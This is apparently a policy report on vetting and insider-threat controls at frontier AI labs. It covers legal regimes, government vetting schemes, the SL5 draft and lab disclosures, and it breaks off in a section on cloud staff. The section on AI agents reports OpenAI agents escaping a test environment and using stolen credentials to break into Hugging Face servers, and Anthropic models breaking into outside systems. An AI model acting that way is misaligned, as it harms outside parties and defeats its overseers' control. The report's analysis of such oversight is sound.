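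### Britain and the European Union

Labs in Europe face tighter limits. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company can generally use records of criminal convictions only if EU or national law specifically allows it. An employee's consent is rarely enough, because regulators doubt that someone who needs the job can freely refuse. Employees in most European countries can also challenge an unjustified dismissal, so a lab there could not rely on at-will employment.

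Britain has kept similar data rules since leaving the EU, but it offers some powers that American companies lack. Any employer can ask an applicant for an official certificate of recent convictions. The National Security Act 2023 made it a crime to obtain or disclose trade secrets for a foreign power, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. As in American economic espionage cases, prosecutors must prove the link to a foreign power.

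### Why these protections exist

Employment and privacy laws protect people from mistakes that a security team may never notice. The U.S. Department of Justice received many examples of false or incomplete criminal records harming people who were looking for work. Applicants can correct these errors only if they see the report. If a lab rejects them without explanation, it loses a good employee without finding out.

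Mistakes of this kind are especially likely to hurt researchers born in China. In January 2021, federal agents arrested Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, and prosecutors accused him of hiding ties to China from the government. They dropped the case a year later, saying they could no longer prove it. Unlike Chen, a researcher whom a lab quietly rejects over the same suspicion has no lawyers or public court record to help clear their name.

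Suspicion based on background is also a poor way to identify spies. Suppose 500 of a lab's 2,000 employees have close relatives in China, and one of the 500 is a spy. Barring all 500 from sensitive work would stop the spy but also exclude 499 innocent people, a quarter of the staff. It would not stop a spy among the other 1,500, and that spy might resemble Aldrich Ames or Robert Hanssen.

Labs would also lose much of their talent if they excluded foreign researchers. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Lyons wants far more counterintelligence checks but warned Congress not to target Chinese people, because the Chinese government often coerces them and some do not know who is really recruiting them.

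*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes a narrower change than Lyons does, with Congress overriding procedural rules like ICRAA's only for certain sensitive AI jobs. Alternatively, the government could keep the sensitive findings and give the lab only a recommendation about access. This would prevent a spy from reading the report, but an innocent applicant would not see it either, and the lab could not judge whether the recommendation was sound.

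If Congress removed ICRAA's protections without replacing them, applicants to AI labs could have fewer rights than applicants for a Top Secret clearance, who receive written reasons for a denial and can respond. A fairer exemption would let the lab withhold sources and methods but require it to tell the applicant the main concern. Someone outside the hiring team could then review the full file, much as reactor companies provide an independent review when they deny someone access.

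## How private employers obtain government vetting, and what is offered to AI labs

Companies that guard classified information, nuclear reactors, dangerous pathogens or ports can get federal help vetting their staff because Congress made exceptions for them. No such law covers AI labs. In June 2026, however, President Trump directed agencies to form security partnerships with AI companies, and these partnerships could include help with vetting.

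### Clearances for defense contractors

The most thorough vetting is for companies that do classified work. The company itself first needs a facility clearance, and a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it for work that requires access to classified information.

DCSA then clears the company's senior managers and security officer and examines the company's foreign ties. Required disclosures include any foreign holding of 5% or more of the company's shares. Foreign investment does not rule out a clearance, but a company under foreign control may have to let cleared American citizens vote the foreign owner's shares. AI labs would face questions about foreign investment because state investment funds from the Gulf have invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

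A cleared company submits the names of employees who need classified access, and the government investigates them. The company learns who is eligible but does not receive the investigation file. It must keep its requests to a minimum and may not build up a pool of cleared staff for future work.

An AI lab could use this route for engineers who adapt a model for a classified network, but not for colleagues who look after the same model's weights on commercial servers, unless those colleagues also needed classified information.

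The Department of Homeland Security can sponsor clearances for selected people at companies that run critical infrastructure, even without a contract, so that it can share classified warnings with them. That could help a lab's security chief learn about threats, but it is not a way to vet a workforce.

### Reactor workers and pathogen researchers

Reactor owners get less from the government but decide for themselves whom to admit. Under section 149 of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 1986, a company sends workers' fingerprints to the FBI through the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and receives their criminal records. Before refusing someone because of a record, the company must show them the record and give them at least ten days to start correcting any errors. It cannot refuse someone solely because of an arrest that ended in acquittal.

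The government runs a broader check on people who need access to anthrax, Ebola virus and other listed pathogens. Many of the laboratories that hold these pathogens belong to universities and companies. Under a 2002 law, a laboratory submits the names of these people, and the FBI searches criminal, immigration and national security databases. The law excludes several groups, including people with serious convictions, users of illegal drugs and most citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. Officials can also refuse anyone whom a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of being an agent of a foreign power.

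Unlike the clearance system, the pathogen law also lets most foreign researchers qualify. But a database search cannot find an unsuspected spy or a danger that isn't on record. Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, kept his access for years after Congress passed the law.

### Ports, chemical plants and Australia's AusCheck

At American ports, workers apply for vetting themselves instead of their employers doing so. The Transportation Security Administration checks each applicant's criminal record, immigration status and possible links to terrorism, then issues a card that allows unescorted access to secure areas. The port does not receive the findings, and it relies on guards to inspect the cards properly. In 2011 GAO investigators got into ports with counterfeit cards, and with genuine ones they had obtained by fraud.

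High-risk chemical plants used to submit workers' names to the government, which checked them against its terrorist watchlist. Officials did not routinely tell the plant about a match, because law enforcement might want to investigate first. Congress let the program's legal authority expire on July 28, 2023, and the checks stopped. A vetting program for AI labs could end the same way if its legal authority needed regular renewal.

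Australia runs background checks for several industries through one government service, AusCheck. It began with airports and seaports, and operators of critical infrastructure can now request checks on people in important jobs, with those people's consent. The check can cover criminal records and the right to work, and can include an assessment by ASIO, Australia's domestic intelligence agency. Critical infrastructure includes some data centers that serve the government or other essential industries, so a company that hosts AI models in such a center might qualify, though not simply because it works on AI.

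| Scheme | Who submits the name | What the government checks | What the employer learns | How a worker can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contractors | Company with a facility clearance | Full background investigation | Whether the person is eligible | Written reply, then a hearing |
| Reactors | Plant owner | FBI criminal records | The records themselves | Correct the record, then a review within the company |
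| Pathogen laboratories | Laboratory | Criminal, immigration and national security databases | Approval or denial | Review by the responsible department |
| Ports | The worker | Criminal, immigration and terrorism records | Whether the card is valid | Appeal or waiver, then an administrative judge |
| Chemical plants, until 2023 | Plant, in most cases | Terrorist watchlist | Usually nothing | Request to correct the records |
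| AusCheck for critical infrastructure | Operator | Criminal records, right to work, ASIO assessment | The outcome, and then the operator decides | Usually a tribunal, for an adverse ASIO assessment |

Telling the employer about a suspicion can alert a spy, because one who fails a check learns that the government may be suspicious, and so does the foreign service that sent them. Saying nothing protects the investigation but leaves the suspect in their job. An AI lab that already rotated people off jobs with access to the weights could move a suspect without revealing why.

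### The offer in NSPM-11

Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on June 5, 2026. Section 4(c) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect advanced AI. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting," sharing threat intelligence, running joint exercises in which staff attack a lab's systems to find weaknesses, and improving security at data centers.

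The memorandum does not specify who would submit names, which files agencies would search, what a lab would learn or whether an employee could appeal. Agencies must also act within existing law, so the president cannot use a memorandum to give labs the access to FBI records that Congress gave reactor owners. An agency might still compare names with its own intelligence files and warn a lab about someone.

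The 120 days ended on October 3, and no agency appears to have announced a vetting service for AI labs since. The next day, Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* on a new group led by the Director of National Intelligence that also includes the vice president and the treasury secretary. It is unclear whether the group will deal with vetting. Agencies could be helping labs in secret, since they would not want foreign intelligence services to know whom they were checking.

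AI labs could use government help to check applicants' identities. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic warned investors before its November stock market listing that people using false identities had applied for jobs and would probably continue to. Any American employer can use E-Verify, a government system that checks whether a new employee may legally work, but it can approve an impostor who uses a real person's details. Comparing an applicant's face and fingerprints with passport and visa records would be a better test, and would reveal much less about the applicant's private life than a clearance investigation.

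The White House's other agreement with AI companies does not fill the gap. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a voluntary accord with Trump on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. The controls concern what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and Mascellino mentions no requirement to vet employees. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for the internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies and the government could still add staff vetting.

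### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

A week after NSPM-11, the government restricted foreign employees' access to models at Anthropic without vetting any of them. On June 12 the Commerce Department told the company it needed a license before giving any foreign person access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export law broadly defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee. The order applied both in the United States and abroad, and Fortune (2026) reported that it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

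The department used an "is informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs a license for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called export controls on AI models and on access to them unprecedented. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration also said that Amazon had warned of ways around the models' safeguards and that Anthropic had not responded seriously. Neither reason involved misconduct by Anthropic's employees.

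Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off all its customers and its own foreign employees. On June 26 Lutnick lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for those employees and for a list of approved organizations. Fable 5 remained restricted until June 30, when he withdrew the controls on both models, including those on foreigners in the United States, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic's foreign staff had needed a license for two weeks to use Mythos 5 and for 18 days to use Fable 5.

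The withdrawal applied only to those two models, so the department could send another letter about a future one. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality.

Nationality is a poor substitute for vetting. The order would have kept out a British safety researcher on a work visa, but not an American citizen who spied for a foreign government, as Aldrich Ames did.

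### Deemed exports

The restrictions on staff inside the United States depended on the older deemed export rule. If an engineer in San Francisco gives controlled source code to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to China. The rule does not apply if the colleague is a permanent resident. Chipmakers, aerospace companies and universities have followed the rule for decades.

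Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the deemed export rule covers using an AI model. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

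The department could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. The essay's counterargument is that engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the rules do not treat sharing the finished program with a foreigner as a deemed export. A small legal technology company sued over the order on June 23. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the government may never have to defend that interpretation in court.

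The government's legal case is stronger for the lab's employees who work directly with the weights, because they probably do receive the technology. But the department's regular list of controlled items had no entry for model weights. A Biden administration rule would have added one, but the department rescinded it in May 2025. So without a special letter, a lab would not normally need a license just because a foreign employee works with the weights.

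### Technology control plans

Companies manage deemed exports with technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may see what. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. A chip company might give a foreign engineer access to most of its building and files but keep that person away from one controlled manufacturing process until it gets a license.

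Khawam and Schnabel, writing in Just Security, propose that AI labs adopt a version of such plans that records what employees ask internal models and how the models respond. Conventional plans track who opened which file, but an unreleased AI model can produce controlled technical information that is not in any file, for example during a test of whether it can help design a weapon.

Their plan matches the amount of vetting to the harm an employee could do:

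- For most employees, the lab would check immigration status and government lists of restricted people.
- For those who use unreleased models or run dangerous-capability tests, it would also review their foreign ties.
- For the few who could move weights or disable safeguards, it would use a detailed questionnaire, criteria adapted from the government's clearance guidelines and continuous vetting.

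Some employees would still need a license. Commerce Department rules let companies share certain technology with citizens of partner countries without one, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. Each application covers one person, who has to stay away from the controlled work while waiting. Separate rules cover military technology, and under them the government's policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese citizens. Khawam and Schnabel would keep those employees out of tests meant to draw weapons information from a model, but not out of AI research generally.

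This sensibly limits the number of people who face intrusive checks, but it is mainly a plan for complying with export law. A lab that applied the upper levels only to foreigners would miss most kinds of insider in the American espionage record. The lab should base the level of vetting on the job, whatever the employee's nationality.

### The cost of losing foreign researchers

A ban on foreign staff would seriously damage American labs. Khawam and Schnabel cite MacroPolo, a research group that tracks AI talent, which found that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had done their undergraduate degrees in China, up from 29% five years earlier. MacroPolo also found that 72% of AI researchers educated in China worked at American institutions.

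These figures describe where people studied, not their citizenship. A deemed-export rule would not affect the researchers who have since become U.S. citizens or permanent residents. Fewer employees would therefore lose access than the figures might suggest, but labs do not publish the number.

Researchers who leave could also strengthen rivals. China runs recruitment programs for foreign-trained scientists, and those who go home take years of algorithmic insights with them, which is legal when the insights are general skills. A policy meant to stop a few thefts could therefore transfer more know-how than it protects. Khawam and Schnabel cite a report in *The Information* that administration officials had considered barring foreign employees from frontier models but dropped the idea from a June executive order after companies objected.

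Under the final order, developers may give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before wider release, subject to protections against insider risk, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). Those protections matter because federal employees and contractors who test a model become insiders too, and could steal from it or leak information about it.

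### Waiting for the government

Government vetting could also slow labs down. Contractors wait an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance. If a lab hired 500 people a year and each had to wait that long before starting sensitive work, about 333 of them would be waiting at any time. If only ten hires a year needed the full check, about seven would be waiting.

In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on DCSA's use of AI to speed up checks in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*. An agency official described having AI make "little tiny decisions," then bring them to a human. This may remove much clerical work, but DCSA's investigations for high-risk positions still took nearly three months on average that quarter.

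A database search like the one for pathogen researchers should be much faster because nobody has to interview neighbors and former colleagues, but it would also find less. For a lab, a quick search for suspected foreign agents might be more useful than a long investigation of old debts, especially if the lab's own controls prevent anyone from copying the weights by themselves.

### Government influence over labs

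An agency that decides who may work at a lab could use that power for purposes other than security. It might delay approvals for a lab that had refused a government contract, or reject a researcher who had criticized the administration. The lab would find this hard to prove if the agency's reasons were classified. Courts might not help much, because they rarely question the government's clearance decisions.

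The government has already clashed with one lab over limits on the use of its model. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz recount how Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. Horowitz also doubts whether people will trust this White House to keep the memorandum's promises about accountability.

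Alongside the partnerships, NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) asks whether joining a planned reserve of private AI experts might become an unofficial condition of government business. Labs could face the same pressure to accept government vetting. A lab might still have good reasons to accept it, since without government help it is unlikely to discover that an applicant is already under suspicion.

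Congress could limit this influence by using the pathogen law as a model. It could restrict the checks to people who can copy weights or disable safeguards, list the permitted grounds for refusal and set a deadline for each decision. It could also let noncitizens qualify and give anyone refused an appeal to officials outside the agency that made the decision. The pathogen law's appeal is weaker because officials can consider secret evidence without showing it to the applicant. An independent reviewer with a clearance could examine such evidence on the applicant's behalf, but would have to question the applicant without revealing it.

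## What AI labs have adopted and what it costs them

Since no agency has announced a vetting service for AI labs, the labs must decide how closely to vet and watch their staff. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have drafted the fullest set of rules for doing this privately. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project whose goal is for labs to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed, but they may not endorse all of the draft, and their companies may not follow it.

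### The SL5 draft's rules for staff

The draft, published in March 2026 as version 0.1, assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, from Level 1 for ordinary corporate access to Level 5 for custodians, who handle the weights of the most capable models. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86," a form modeled on the government's clearance questionnaire, and the lab checks it using sources that private companies can lawfully access. For the top two levels, the lab also interviews the person and their references.

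| Level | Checks and monitoring | Duties the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Private SF-86, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Confidentiality agreement, acknowledgment of monitoring |
| 3 | Private SF-86, closer monitoring | Report foreign contacts, accept limits on second jobs |
| 4 | The same, plus interviews | Tell the lab about travel, follow dual authorization |
| 5 | The same, with the most intensive monitoring | Follow custodian rules, accept restrictions after leaving |

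The lab would screen level 1 staff again every 18 months and level 5 staff every 13 months. The government used to wait five years before reinvestigating someone with a Top Secret clearance. A lab with 2,000 employees would have to complete at least 1,333 rescreenings a year, or more than five every working day. Part of this large workload would go to screening people who have no access to anything valuable. Because level 5 staff would be rescreened only five months sooner than level 1 staff, most of the extra protection at level 5 would have to come from interviews and monitoring.

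Some of the rules would be weaker than the government rules they are based on. Lying on a Private SF-86 would not usually be a crime, and California courts would probably refuse to enforce a restriction on former custodians that amounted to a noncompete.

Thiergart and colleagues describe their design as the strongest feasible private approximation of a clearance system, but admit that private vetting is "inherently limited." They suggest that labs may need government help through classified contracts, information sharing or new laws. The partnerships in NSPM-11 could provide some of that information sharing. The draft relies on dual authorization to make up for what vetting misses, and at least one level 5 custodian must take part in any operation on the weights.

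### Custodians and escorts

The strictest rules apply in "Red Zones," shielded areas that contain every computer on the lab's protected network. Two authorized people must be present at all times. Only level 5 staff may enter unescorted, and one of them must escort anyone else, including level 4 staff.

Keeping two custodians in one Red Zone around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or nine full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and sick leave. Researchers would be a bigger problem because the lab would develop and train its models on the protected network. The people doing that work would have to sit in Red Zones, and each would need either level 5 status or a constant escort.

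Suppose a lab gave 300 researchers level 5 status so that they wouldn't need escorts. If each had an independent 1% chance of being compromised, there would be about an 80% chance that at least two were compromised, compared with less than 2% for 20 custodians. The draft grants level 5 staff permission both to enter a Red Zone and to approve operations on the weights. A lab could avoid much of this risk by granting the two permissions separately.

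Under the draft, hardware would also limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, a safeguard that does not depend on trusting anyone. At one megabit per second, for example, two terabytes of weights would take about six months to copy. The task force has not yet chosen a limit. A slow connection would do little to protect a training method that fits in a short message.

### RAND's measures for insights

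The people Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted considered spying through human sources highly feasible for attackers at every level of resources, from amateurs to the most capable states. Employees who talk too freely at conferences or social events are also a major risk, and vetting does little to stop them because they mean no harm.

The RAND measures get stricter more gradually than the SL5 draft's. RAND's first two levels are ordinary good practice, a company could probably reach the third without changing its basic structure, and vetting to government standards begins only at the fourth. The SL5 draft calls for a long disclosure form even from level 1 staff, but it is meant for labs that have already decided to defend against the most capable states.

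Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top two levels to reduce productivity more when protecting insights than when protecting weights, because the restrictions have to cover everyday conversations and documents. A lab might therefore reasonably choose strong protection for its weights and weaker protection for its insights. The RAND framework describes what each level would require and leaves the lab to judge whether it is worth adopting.

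### Anthropic's promises about insiders

Anthropic has published more about its plans than most labs and has changed its promises several times. In October 2024 it described the controls it intended to adopt under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its standard for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026), the controls included several internal clearance levels, a program to encourage staff to report risks, decoy files that look like model weights, and searches for listening devices.

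Decoys avoid many of the false alarms that other monitoring produces, because honest employees rarely have a reason to open them. But Anthropic called these plans non-binding, so they do not show which controls are in place.

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its security standard promised to protect against. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders," but the revised version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. It therefore left out the employees best placed to steal the model weights, those with lasting access to the systems that process them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that Anthropic was applying the standard for the first time that month, to its Claude Opus 4 model.

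The standard still required protection against ordinary employees and corporate espionage teams. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online critique, argues that the company probably fails to meet even this standard, because it would have to withstand espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 8 separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that once AI can automate AI research, developers should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the most access, including the chief executive, could not use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this recommendation on its own, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace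 of AI development.

Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had expected to coordinate with governments on safeguards that would be difficult for one company to achieve. It now recommends roughly RAND's fourth security level for the automated research stage, though the SL5 Task Force envisions the fifth for that stage.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) sets a target of January 1, 2027 for moving toward "eyes on everything." Anthropic would keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behavior by people or AI systems. The company treats this as a public goal rather than a firm commitment.

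The public version of the roadmap leaves out some details, partly to avoid helping attackers, but every full-time employee gets the complete version. This lets staff judge whether the company is keeping its word, but it would also let a planted employee read about its defenses. Government guidance advises agencies to hide the details of monitoring alerts even from their own IT staff.

### What OpenAI, Google and Meta have disclosed

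Several labs have hired people from intelligence and law enforcement. According to Constantin, who summarized a Financial Times investigation in November 2026, OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director. Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring its own employees.

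Former government security officials who work at AI labs know how foreign intelligence services recruit and how to investigate a suspect without alarming them, but they no longer have their old agencies' legal powers or access to their files.

The labs have also closed off parts of their offices. OpenAI uses turnstiles and what the Financial Times called "tented spaces," and it keeps its private meeting rooms separate from its public ones. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit. These barriers let fewer people glimpse a screen or overhear a conversation, but they do not stop someone who works inside. The rules on access also have to be enforced, since the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room allegedly had no authority to be there.

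Anthropic warned investors about applicants with false identities and also warned that competitors or state-backed groups could pressure employees after they join. Identity checks can't protect honest employees from later threats.

The formal safety policies of the other three companies say far less about vetting than the SL5 draft does. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends RAND security levels based on a model's abilities, up to about the fourth level for models that could fully automate AI research. Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* allows only a small number of experts to access the most dangerous models. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires stronger security controls for models that reach "High" capability.

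California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from theft by people inside or outside the company. A general description is enough, so developers do not have to show outsiders how well the protection works.

### Which claims outsiders have checked

Most public information about labs' personnel security comes from the labs themselves or from unnamed people who know their plans. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that leading labs are at about RAND's third security level, which should stop an insider acting alone but not one working for a capable state. This estimate is an outsider's judgment and isn't based on an inspection.

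| Claim | Who made it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic vets staff strictly and monitors insider risk | Anthropic, to the Financial Times | No public audit |
| Two people must approve access to Anthropic's weights | Anthropic | No public audit |
| OpenAI and Meta restrict parts of their offices | People familiar with the companies' plans | Press reports, but no public inspection |
| The risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's own models misbehaving is low | Anthropic | METR reviewed it in October 2026 |

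METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tentatively agreed with Anthropic about the risk, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, but thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review covered how AI models behave and did not test how Anthropic vets people. Still, it shows that an outsider with access to confidential examples can reach a less favorable view than the published material supports.

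Anthropic has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose its board, the power to demand an outside review of its risk reports. The trust had not used this power when The Next Web reported on it. A review of personnel security could be fairly simple. An outside team could sample the files of people with access to model weights and check that the lab had completed the promised interviews.

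### Slower research

Security measures take up research time, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks, which have no internet connection, would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security and run real work on them to measure how much productivity it would lose. It concentrated on computing and did little on physical security. The company has not released the results, but it plans to start running some models in isolated environments soon.

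Suppose, for illustration, that strict security slows a lab's research by 10%, so that it loses 1.2 months of progress every year. A rival that stole a full year's insights would gain 12 months at once. If the lab cares only about its lead over that rival, the measures are worth having if they reduce the yearly chance of such a theft by more than ten percentage points. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that a year's algorithmic progress is worth roughly a threefold saving in computing power, based on language models from 2012 to 2023.

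The calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do with a dangerous model, which would justify stricter security. It also leaves out competitors that neither steal nor slow down. A lab notices these competitors catching up every month but may never learn that its precautions prevented a theft, so its managers will tend to underrate the benefit of those precautions.

Labs also have little time. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes current best practice as below Security Level 5 (SL5) and predicts that labs will probably automate AI research before they reach it. Anthropic thinks this automation is plausible as early as the start of 2027, at least a year before the task force's target date. Building shielded rooms takes years, but a lab could start much of the personnel work now, such as deciding which jobs are sensitive and training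 people to interview candidates.

### Recruitment

Strict security rules may also make it harder for a lab to recruit. A researcher with several job offers may prefer a lab that doesn't require staff to list foreign friends or report holidays in advance. There seem to be no public figures on how many people turn down AI jobs for this reason. The rules would put a lab at less of a disadvantage if all the leading labs adopted similar ones.

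Rules that depend on nationality would burden labs more. The SL5 draft leaves open how to screen people who are not US citizens, or who work in foreign offices, to an equivalent standard. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors immigration limits could make it harder to recruit and keep skilled staff. The company had 219 approved beneficiaries of H-1B visas, which are for skilled foreign workers, between fiscal 2021 and 2026. The figure excludes permanent residents and people on other visas.

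In the same filing, Anthropic warned that its positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel." Government vetting of foreign staff would increase that risk.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three AI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organization, according to reports cited in Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).

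ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes the researchers' side, which they gave in online posts and a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident involving its AI agents. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

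OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies," and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It said it needed a high degree of trust to do its work, but did not describe what the researchers had shared.

OpenAI's argument is familiar in personnel security. A company loses control of its secrets if each employee decides alone what is safe to send out, even if everyone means well. But a company that wanted to punish critics could give the same explanation and cite confidentiality as a reason not to elaborate. To judge between the two accounts, an outsider would need to know what OpenAI's rules allowed people to tell METR, what the three sent, and how the company had treated similar lapses by employees who had not criticized it.

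The researchers also said the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged others from speaking freely about safety. If so, security could suffer too, because insider threat programs depend on employees being willing to report concerns. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other groups would assess its work from inside the company. The groups can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

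A lab could prevent some of these disputes by having someone outside the research team approve material before it goes to an evaluator. This would give the researcher a record of permission and the lab a record of what it shared.

### Monitoring and dissent

The logs that could expose a thief like Linwei Ding also contain evidence of which employees have been writing to a journalist, a regulator or a union. An AI system that reads every message would make these employees much easier to find. The whistleblower protection in the 2011 executive order on insider threats does not cover a private lab's own systems, so a lab would need its own rule. That rule could, for example, limit automatic alerts to the movement of protected files, require a lawyer's approval before anyone reads an employee's messages, and let an outside auditor examine the security team's searches.

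SB 53 gives some legal protection to employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents at developers of the most advanced models. Developers may not punish these employees for reporting a reasonable belief that the company has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe, such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

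The three OpenAI researchers probably did the kind of work that SB 53 covers. But the law doesn't list nonprofit evaluators such as METR among the people who may receive a report, so it would probably not protect someone who sent METR documents without permission. It could protect a researcher whom a lab fired for warning a manager about a catastrophic danger, even if the lab gave another reason.

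Other laws protect people who report lawbreaking. California's Labor Code protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe is a violation to a manager or the government. Federal securities law protects people who report violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which could matter if a company misled investors about its safeguards. But much of what worries AI researchers is legal, and these laws generally do not protect someone who publishes trade secrets.

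Companies can fill some of the gap with their own policies. In March 2026 Anthropic published a new version of its anti-retaliation policy, which added ways to report violations of its safety rules and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. Asking informally is easier than making a formal accusation, but employees still have to trust the company to follow its policy.

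### AI agents with staff access

Labs now give AI agents access that only employees used to have. Vetting cannot cover these agents, because they have no past jobs or debts to check and no career to lose. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information for a task. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned AI models as a distinct kind of insider threat, but leave specific measures against them to a later draft. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic extended its monitoring to most internal use of its most capable agents after its own models broke into outside systems. Access limits, logs and dual authorization can restrain both agents and people, but a lab should not count two copies of the same model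 as two approvers, because they have the same flaws.

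## Cloud providers and data center staff

A lab can vet its own staff and require two of them to approve every copy of the weights, but the weights often sit on another company's machines. Google runs its models in its own data centers. Anthropic spreads its computing across Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and other providers, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at two data centers, according to SpaceX's stock market filing, quoted in Willison (2026). Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, also sell models that compete with Anthropic's.

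A lab does not hire its cloud providers' staff, see their personnel files or monitor their computers. Linwei Ding, who stole designs from Google, worked on software for the company's AI data centers. An outside lab that rents computing from Google depends on people in jobs like his but cannot vet them.

In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) noted that some labs still kept weights on researchers' laptops, but expected them to move toward keeping weights only in data centers. This move would give a lab's own staff fewer chances to steal a model, so the provider's staff would account for a larger share of the remaining risk.

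### Who can reach the weights

Several groups of people at a provider could reach a customer's data or help someone else do so:

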